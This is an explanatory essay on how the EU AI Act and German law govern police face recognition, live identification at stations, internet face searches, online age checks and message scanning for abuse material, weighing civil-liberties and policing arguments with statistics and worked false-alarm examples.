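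The four-year threshold applies to the maximum sentence a court could impose, not the sentence the suspect is likely to receive. In Germany, selling a small quantity of cocaine can bring up to five years in prison, so it formally meets both tests. Police must still show that the measure is proportionate, which should stop them from scanning a station for a street dealer.

A court or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding has to check this before each use. It needs objective evidence or clear indications, and must consider where and how long the system will run and whom it will affect. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must also have assessed its effects on fundamental rights and registered it in the non-public part of the EU database.

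In an urgent case, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. They may postpone the registration, but not the assessment of fundamental rights. If the court or authority refuses authorisation, police must stop at once and delete all data and results. A match may not be the only basis for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person.

The leaked list differs from the law on several of these points. It allowed 48 hours for an urgent request and let police postpone the fundamental-rights assessment. Its third purpose covered any "natural person" sought in an investigation, which could have included witnesses, whereas the law limits this purpose to suspects. But the list accepted only a court as the authorising body and did not mention missing people in general. Overall, the exception became narrower in the final days, and it is much narrower than in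 the 2021 draft.

### The dispute over exceptions

The governments justify the exceptions by pointing to emergencies. An abducted child, or someone on the way to carry out an attack, may pass a station camera minutes after the police receive a photograph. Officers cannot watch hundreds of screens, and searching the recordings the next day may be too late. Under an absolute ban, police with a photograph, a live camera feed and a judge's permission would still have to search by eye. This is a serious argument, and the limits on purpose and the requirement for prior authorisation partly address the worry about abuse.

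Civil-liberties groups reply that police cannot use an exception unless they already have cameras of sufficient quality, software connected to them and a database of faces. The rule for urgent cases supports this argument, because police can only start immediately if the system is already installed. To find one person, the software has to measure the face of everyone who walks past. Once a city has paid for the system, each further use costs little, and a later parliament can add offences to the list. Köver made a similar prediction in 2018, that governments would extend surveillance of refugees to other people.

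The reply's point about passers-by is stronger than its prediction that the list of purposes will grow. The software scans passers-by whether the reason for the search is good or bad, but the list shrank during the negotiations on the AI Act. A full ban on live identification would also leave many cameras and police photograph databases in place, because they exist for other reasons.

National supervisors must send the Commission annual reports, which should provide some evidence of how police actually use the exceptions. The reports must include the number of authorisation requests and their results, and the Commission must publish a summary. A high approval rate would not prove that the courts were careless, because police may bring only strong cases. But if most requests concerned drug offences and very few concerned abductions, the governments' main examples would look unrepresentative.

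### Germany's calls for a stricter ban

Germany could have banned all police use of live identification. In their 2021 coalition agreement, the Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats promised to rule out biometric recognition in public places. But their government worked in the Council for rules that would partly allow it, according to an article listed under *Remote Biometric Identification*. After the deal on the AI Act, civil-society organisations called on the government in an open letter to ban biometric surveillance at least in Germany.

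Members of parliament from the governing parties also demanded a German ban on real-time face and emotion recognition, according to a report listed on the tag page for the Free Democrat *Maximilian Funke-Kaiser*. In a later report listed there, an SPD home affairs politician wanted to keep the exceptions because of the increased threat. Other coalition members told netzpolitik.org that they still favoured a ban. The coalition broke up in November 2024 without passing one. Neither tag page shows who wrote these articles.

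Without an explicit ban, people are protected from the exceptions only until a parliament passes the national law that police need to use them, and Germany's sixteen states have their own police laws. Retrospective identification does not depend on a country opting in under the AI Act, so only a stricter national rule, which the Act expressly allows, would prevent it. A federal ban would probably not have covered all police use, because the states are responsible for most police work to prevent threats.

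### The implementing law and later deadlines

Germany should have named its supervisory authorities by August 2025. The Bundestag passed the necessary law on 11 June 2026, and it took effect on 29 July, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). The law covers supervision, support for innovation and fines. It neither bans real-time identification nor permits police to use it, so that is still left to federal and state laws on policing and criminal procedure.

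The main supervisor is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) creates a separate chamber within the agency to supervise high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts. The chamber consists of the agency's president and vice-presidents and may not take instructions from anyone. The AI Act would also have let Germany give this work to its data protection authorities.

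Although independent, the chamber has limited power over police. It does not supervise the bodies of the German states, including the police forces that employ most of the country's officers. Each state chooses the authorities that supervise its own bodies. The chamber also cannot review whether a particular use of real-time or retrospective identification met the Act's conditions. The courts and the authorities that check police handling of personal data do that. Before acting against a public body, a supervisor must normally hear from that body's superior authority. It can skip this step in an emergency, unless the body is a law-enforcement authority. Supervisors cannot fine public bodies.

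The Bundesnetzagentur may enforce the Act against the federal tax administration only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree in time, the ministry takes over the case. It is surprising to weaken outside supervision of a tax authority after the Dutch benefits scandal.

In the same month, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in fields such as policing, migration and benefits from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It left the ban on real-time identification and its exceptions unchanged. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

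The delay affects retrospective identification because the authorisation rule is one of these duties. Systems that public authorities are already using by then need not comply until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. For now, police who search recordings must follow data-protection and criminal-procedure law, but not the AI Act's new safeguards. The negotiators' 2023 compromise may therefore have little effect on existing police software until the end of the decade.

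### The dispute over a public register

In a statement on the draft German law, AlgorithmWatch (2025) criticised the lack of a national transparency register. It wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to run one, so that people could see where and when authorities use AI and how they protect fundamental rights. netzpolitik.org had earlier recommended the Dutch register as a model.

The Bundestag (2026) did add a register before passing the law, but it covers high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and road traffic. The public cannot see it, the agency may not pass entries to third parties, and state bodies do not have to register. The AI Act requires countries to record these systems nationally. There is a reasonable case for keeping the register secret, since a public list could help someone plan an attack on a power grid.

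That reason does not apply to software that sorts benefit claims. Some of it will appear in the public part of the EU database, which is an argument against paying for a second register. But that database covers only the fields on the Act's high-risk list, and the public cannot see its policing and migration entries. A national register could also include everyday administrative software, with descriptions in German. It would add something for police systems only if lawmakers also decided how much of the secret entries the public may see.

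## Police face recognition, message scanning and online age checks

Face recognition, message scanning and online age checks all examine many people to find a few: a suspect in a crowd, someone sharing pictures of child abuse, a twelve-year-old on a platform for older users. Most of the people examined are not the ones being sought, so even rare errors can affect more people than the system correctly identifies. Police face recognition has the most developed record of the three in Germany. Police there compare faces with their own database or a live camera feed, and a pending bill would also let them use photos from the internet.

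### Searching the police database

The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) has run a face recognition system called GES since 2008. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop camera or a witness's phone. The software converts the facial features into a numerical template and compares it with the templates of photos in INPOL, the police forces' shared database. In under a second it lists candidates in order of similarity, and at least two photo specialists then check them.

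INPOL holds 7.6 million photos of 5.4 million people, according to *Use of facial recognition for suspect identification rises sharply among German police* (2026), which draws on a government answer to a parliamentary question. Federal and state criminal police ran 313,500 searches in 2025. The table adds figures for 2023 from *New police technology in Germany unleashed facial recognition takes off* (2024).

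| Criminal police, federal and state | Searches | People identified | Identified per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,990 | 1,683 | 17 |
| 2024 | 121,000 | 1,385 | 11 |
| 2025 | 313,500 | 1,833 | 6 |

Searches have roughly tripled in two years, while the number of people identified has risen by 9 percent. This does not show that the software has got worse, because a search fails whenever the person is not in the database. Officers may also run the same picture several times or search every frame of a video, and each search counts separately. Searching is easier now that officers can use an app on their phones, so they probably try it with poorer pictures and in smaller cases than before. The police also count "investigative leads", where the software finds a similarity but the specialists cannot confirm an identity. The criminal police recorded about 22,000 of these in 2025,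 twice as many as the year before.

Police have an understandable reason to want the system, because without it an officer who has a clear picture of a thief but no name can do little except show the picture to colleagues. Holger Münch, the BKA's president, has also said that the software introduced in September 2024 brought the error rate below 1 percent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of error it measures. Software that rarely misses a person who is in the database may still rank an innocent lookalike first when the culprit isn't there.

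The specialists are the main protection against this. The BKA is moving about 50 staff out of face recognition by the end of 2026 because it needs fewer manual comparisons, but it is keeping the final check. The AI Act requires that check, though the EU has postponed the requirement along with the others for high-risk systems.

Even a perfectly accurate search would treat people unequally. More than half of the people in INPOL are asylum seekers or rejected applicants, who are included whether or not anyone ever suspected them of a crime. The others are there because police photographed and fingerprinted them as suspects. If an asylum seeker and a German with no police record each steal a bicycle in front of a camera, GES can identify only the asylum seeker. A chapter in the journal *Studies in Criminal Law*, quoted in the article on the 2025 figures, adds that people whom police stop more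 often are more likely to end up in the database, and that police can then use their faces to link them to later offences.

The Federal Police, who guard borders, railway stations and airports, identified 5,328 people in about 30,000 searches, a far higher rate than the criminal police. This is probably because they use GES mainly to check migrants at the border, the group that INPOL covers best.

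### Live recognition at stations

In live recognition, police instead start with a watchlist of people they are looking for, and software compares every face that passes a camera with the watchlist photos. If the similarity exceeds a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

Hesse began using face recognition around Frankfurt's main station in summer 2025. *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), a Left party motion in the Bundestag, calls this the first regular deployment in Germany and a precedent that opens the way to wider use. The claim is limited to regular deployment, since police in Saxony had already used face recognition in 21 investigations by 2024.

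The Federal Police will be next. On 25 September 2026 the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, passed a law that lets them use live face recognition at stations and other places under their responsibility "in special danger situations". The Bundestag had to repeat its July vote because the law needed a majority of all members, not just of those present. This time the law received 322 votes, six more than necessary, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). Supporters gave the search for a kidnapped child as an example. The power appears narrower than the AI Act's exceptions because it is limited to dangers, while the exceptions would also let Germany allow live searches for people suspected of certain serious crimes. It still clearly departs from the ban that the previous coalition promised in 2021.

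The same law allows software that recognises movements, such as a person raising a fist, drawing a knife or falling onto the tracks. This software can work without identifying anyone. Baden-Württemberg's governing parties plan to combine it with face recognition, starting in Mannheim and two other cities, according to an unsigned report on netzpolitik.org's tag page *Biometrische Überwachung*. Jennissen (2026), in *KI für alle*, describes these plans as part of a wave of new federal and state police laws.

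### Nine correct alarms and a hundred false ones

The usefulness of live face recognition depends on how rare the wanted people are. In an invented example, 100,000 people walk through a station in a day and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software recognises 90 percent of the people on the list and raises a false alarm for 0.1 percent of everyone else.

If face recognition software scans 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are wanted, and finds 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags about 100 of the others, police receive about 109 alarms. Only roughly one in twelve of those alarms is correct, even though the software classifies about 99.9 percent of passers-by correctly. A higher match threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the software would also miss more wanted people.

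The rates are invented but plausible. After trials at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, the interior ministry reported a hit rate of about 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. Vogtschmidt and colleagues cite these trials as evidence that false alarms quickly outnumber correct ones. Newer software is better, but even with a false-alarm rate ten times lower, the invented station would still have 10 false alarms for 9 correct ones.

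Police can fairly answer that an alarm does not have to lead to an arrest. An officer will dismiss many false alarms at a glance, and stopping 109 people to find 9 is far more efficient than stopping people at random. A short watchlist also reduces false alarms, because the software compares each passer-by with fewer photos. Using the technology to search for one kidnapped child is therefore easier to justify than using it routinely to search for hundreds of people. The harm to those stopped depends on what the officers do next and on how often the same people are stopped.

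Software often makes more errors with some groups than with others. Suppose that 20,000 of the 100,000 passers-by belong to a minority for whom the false-alarm rate is 0.3 percent, and that the rate for the other 80,000 is 0.05 percent. The station still has 100 false alarms and an overall rate of 0.1 percent. But 60 of the false alarms now involve the minority, and the overall rate doesn't show that its members are six times as likely as others to be wrongly stopped.

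Real differences can be much larger. In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that British police used to search their national database. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly produced a match for 0.04 percent of white people, 4 percent of Asian people and 5.5 percent of Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9 percent. The test covered one program at one setting, used on stored pictures, so the results are weak evidence of how well the cameras in Frankfurt work. But differences this large are a reason for police forces to publish false-alarm rates by group before they start using such a system.

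Vogtschmidt and colleagues argue that face recognition software recognises women and dark-skinned people less well, which can lead to more false alarms. It can also mean that the software overlooks wanted people from these groups more often, which is a problem for the police but doesn't lead to a wrongful stop. Critics sometimes conflate these two errors, but only the false-alarm rate shows which groups will be wrongly identified more often.

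### Searching the internet for a face

A search of INPOL cannot find someone whom the authorities have never photographed. Companies such as PimEyes can find such people because they collect pictures from public websites and store a template of each face. A user uploads a photo and receives links to pages showing similar faces, where a caption or club website may give the person's name. Nearly anyone can appear in the results, including people who never posted a picture of themselves online, and with so many faces stored, many will look alike.

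Supporters of police access can point to the case of Daniela Klette, a fugitive from the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group. A journalist working on a podcast found recent photos of her with PimEyes before police arrested her in Berlin in February 2024. It seemed absurd that journalists could do this and police could not. Verfassungsblog's *„Aber die Journalisten dürfen das doch auch“* (2026) replies that journalists are not on safe legal ground either. That weakens the comparison, but the case is still evidence that such a search can work.

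The government wants to give the power to the BKA, the Federal Police and criminal investigators. Its bills, which are separate from the police law of September 2026, had their first reading in July and were still in committee on 21 September. By the first reading, opponents had collected more than 167,000 signatures (Baack, 2026, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*). The Bundesministerium des Innern justified an earlier draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026), by citing attacks in Mannheim, Solingen, Magdeburg, Aschaffenburg and Hamburg, and the threat from terrorism and organised crime. The attacks are a weak argument for this tool, because in most of them police arrested the suspect at or near the scene and had no unknown face to search for. Organised crime is a better argument, because investigators may have pictures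 of accomplices they can't name.

Köver covered the committee hearing of 21 September in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026). Martina Link, the BKA's vice-president, welcomed the bill's open wording on technology. Link said police could use outside providers such as PimEyes instead of collecting and storing public pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP thought the bill drew a clear line between public data and private communication and allowed access to sensitive data only for a specific reason.

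In the article, Köver objects that Link did not mention that the outside providers break the AI Act too, so the BKA would avoid breaking the rules itself by using companies that do. This argument is Köver's own, not an expert's, and points to the main weakness in the BKA's position. Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch made a related point at the hearing. The Bundestag's research service and an expert report for AlgorithmWatch both concluded that police cannot search the internet for a face without such a database.

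However, the law is less clear than the article suggests. The AI Act's ban on untargeted collection applies to AI systems that create or expand face databases, and it is unclear whether police break it when they only query a database that someone else has built. The research service also saw ways a database might be lawful, for example if investigators built it for a targeted investigation or without using AI. Vogtschmidt and colleagues acknowledge this, although they want to prohibit the practice. The Act also doesn't apply to national security. None of these possibilities obviously covers a commercial service that collects everyone's pictures in advance, which is what Link had in mind.

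Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at a federal university for public administration, told the committee that the bills' safeguards are too weak and that the Constitutional Court's rulings on video surveillance and number-plate readers do not carry over to face searches. According to Verfassungsblog, the draft for criminal investigations did not specify which data police may use, how reliable the software must be or who checks the matches. The Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German bar association, warns that the BKA could search for suspects outside criminal proceedings, where neither prosecutors nor courts would supervise it. Köver reports that almost all the experts except the police representatives wanted changes, and that some wanted the Bundestag to drop the plans entirely. The police representatives supported the bills, but the headline mentions only "experts" who call them unconstitutional.

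A version of this search is already law for asylum seekers. Köver describes it as one of the planned powers, but section 15b of the Asylum Act, as quoted in the Bundesregierung's *Nutzung biometrischer Datenbanken durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2025), already let the migration office compare an applicant's photo with public internet data. The applicant must have no valid passport, and the office must need the comparison to establish identity or nationality. The sequence fits Köver's view from 2018 that governments test surveillance on refugees before extending it to others. It doesn't fully confirm that view, because the previous government tried to give police a similar power in 2024 and failed in the Bundesrat, so refugees came first partly because the police power met more resistance.

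### Checking ages online

Age checks apply to everyone who wants to use a service, because a platform cannot identify the children without also checking the adults. The two main methods fail in different ways.

In a document check, the user shows an identity card and the provider reads the date of birth. Often the user must also take a selfie, which software compares with the photo on the card to stop children from using a parent's. The result is accurate if the document is genuine, but some people have no suitable document, and the provider or a contractor may keep a copy. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor. Many of these users had sent the photos to prove their age. A digital wallet can reduce this risk by confirming that the user is old enough without passing on a name or date of birth.

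Age estimation needs no document. Software trained on faces of known age predicts the user's age from a selfie or short video. The US standards institute NIST tested six such programs in 2024. On visa photos, the most accurate was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in 2014. The errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Newer programs are probably more accurate, but an error of even one or two years matters when the law sets an exact age limit.

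A platform with a minimum age of 16 could let in only people who look at least 19, which would keep out most younger children. It would also turn away many 16- and 17-year-olds and some adults, who would have to show a document. Age estimation spares most adults a document check, but the people the law was written for are those close to the limit, and it tends to work poorly for them.

In their June 2026 podcast, Köver and two colleagues discussed doubts about strict age checks. According to the programme text, the platforms' dangers include a lack of ways to report abuse and excessive data collection, and they affect adults as well as children. The text also raises the question of how else to limit the platforms' power.

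The point about adults is the strongest part of the argument. If an endless feed is harmful, a rule that changes the feed protects adults and children who get past the age check, while a ban for under-16s protects neither group and may give the platform less reason to change anything.

Child-protection advocates reply, with good reason, that regulating design takes years, platforms contest every rule, and children are using the services now. Without a check, children can get around a minimum age by ticking a box. A common limit would also help parents who want to refuse their child an account but do not want the child to be the only one in the class without one. And some protections, such as preventing strangers from writing to minors, work only if the platform can tell which users are minors. The two sides disagree less about the danger than about whether platforms can be made safe for everyone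 soon enough, and whether protecting children justifies asking every adult for proof of age. A milder check, limited to a few risky functions, would be easier to defend than one required for access to every platform.

### Scanning private messages

"Chat control" is the critics' name for EU rules that allow or would require providers to search private messages for child sexual abuse material. To find known images, the provider calculates a digital fingerprint of each picture and checks it against a list of fingerprints of images that specialists have already identified as abuse. A good fingerprint still matches after the picture is resized or slightly edited. False matches are rare, but the method cannot find a picture that is not on the list.

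To find new images, software has to predict from the content whether a picture shows abuse. The best argument for this is that a new image may come from a child who is still in danger. But it is also much more likely than matching known images to lead to accusations against innocent people. In 2021 Google's software flagged photos that a father in San Francisco had taken of his sick toddler for a doctor. Police cleared the man, but Google did not restore his account, *The New York Times* reported the following year. Providers scan billions of ordinary pictures, so the calculation from the invented station example applies here on a far larger scale.

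A temporary exception from EU privacy law allowed voluntary message scanning from 2021 until it expired in April 2026. On 9 July, the Parliament voted on a Council proposal to renew it. More members opposed the proposal than supported it, but their 314 votes fell short of the 360 needed to reject it at that stage (Rudl, 2026, *Freiwillige Chatkontrolle geht mit Verfahrenstrick durch*). The proposal covers known and unknown images. Parliament added an amendment excluding encrypted messages, such as those on Signal or WhatsApp. Proposals to exclude unknown images or to limit scanning to suspects narrowly failed.

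Rudl opens by writing that providers may scan again, but the vote alone did not restore the exception. The Council had three months to adopt Parliament's version unchanged. If it did not, the two institutions would have to negotiate in a conciliation committee. Separate talks on a permanent law were under way. The Commission's original proposal for that law would have extended scanning to encrypted services by checking messages on the user's device before encryption. Rudl is one of several colleagues of Köver's who cover this subject for netzpolitik.org.
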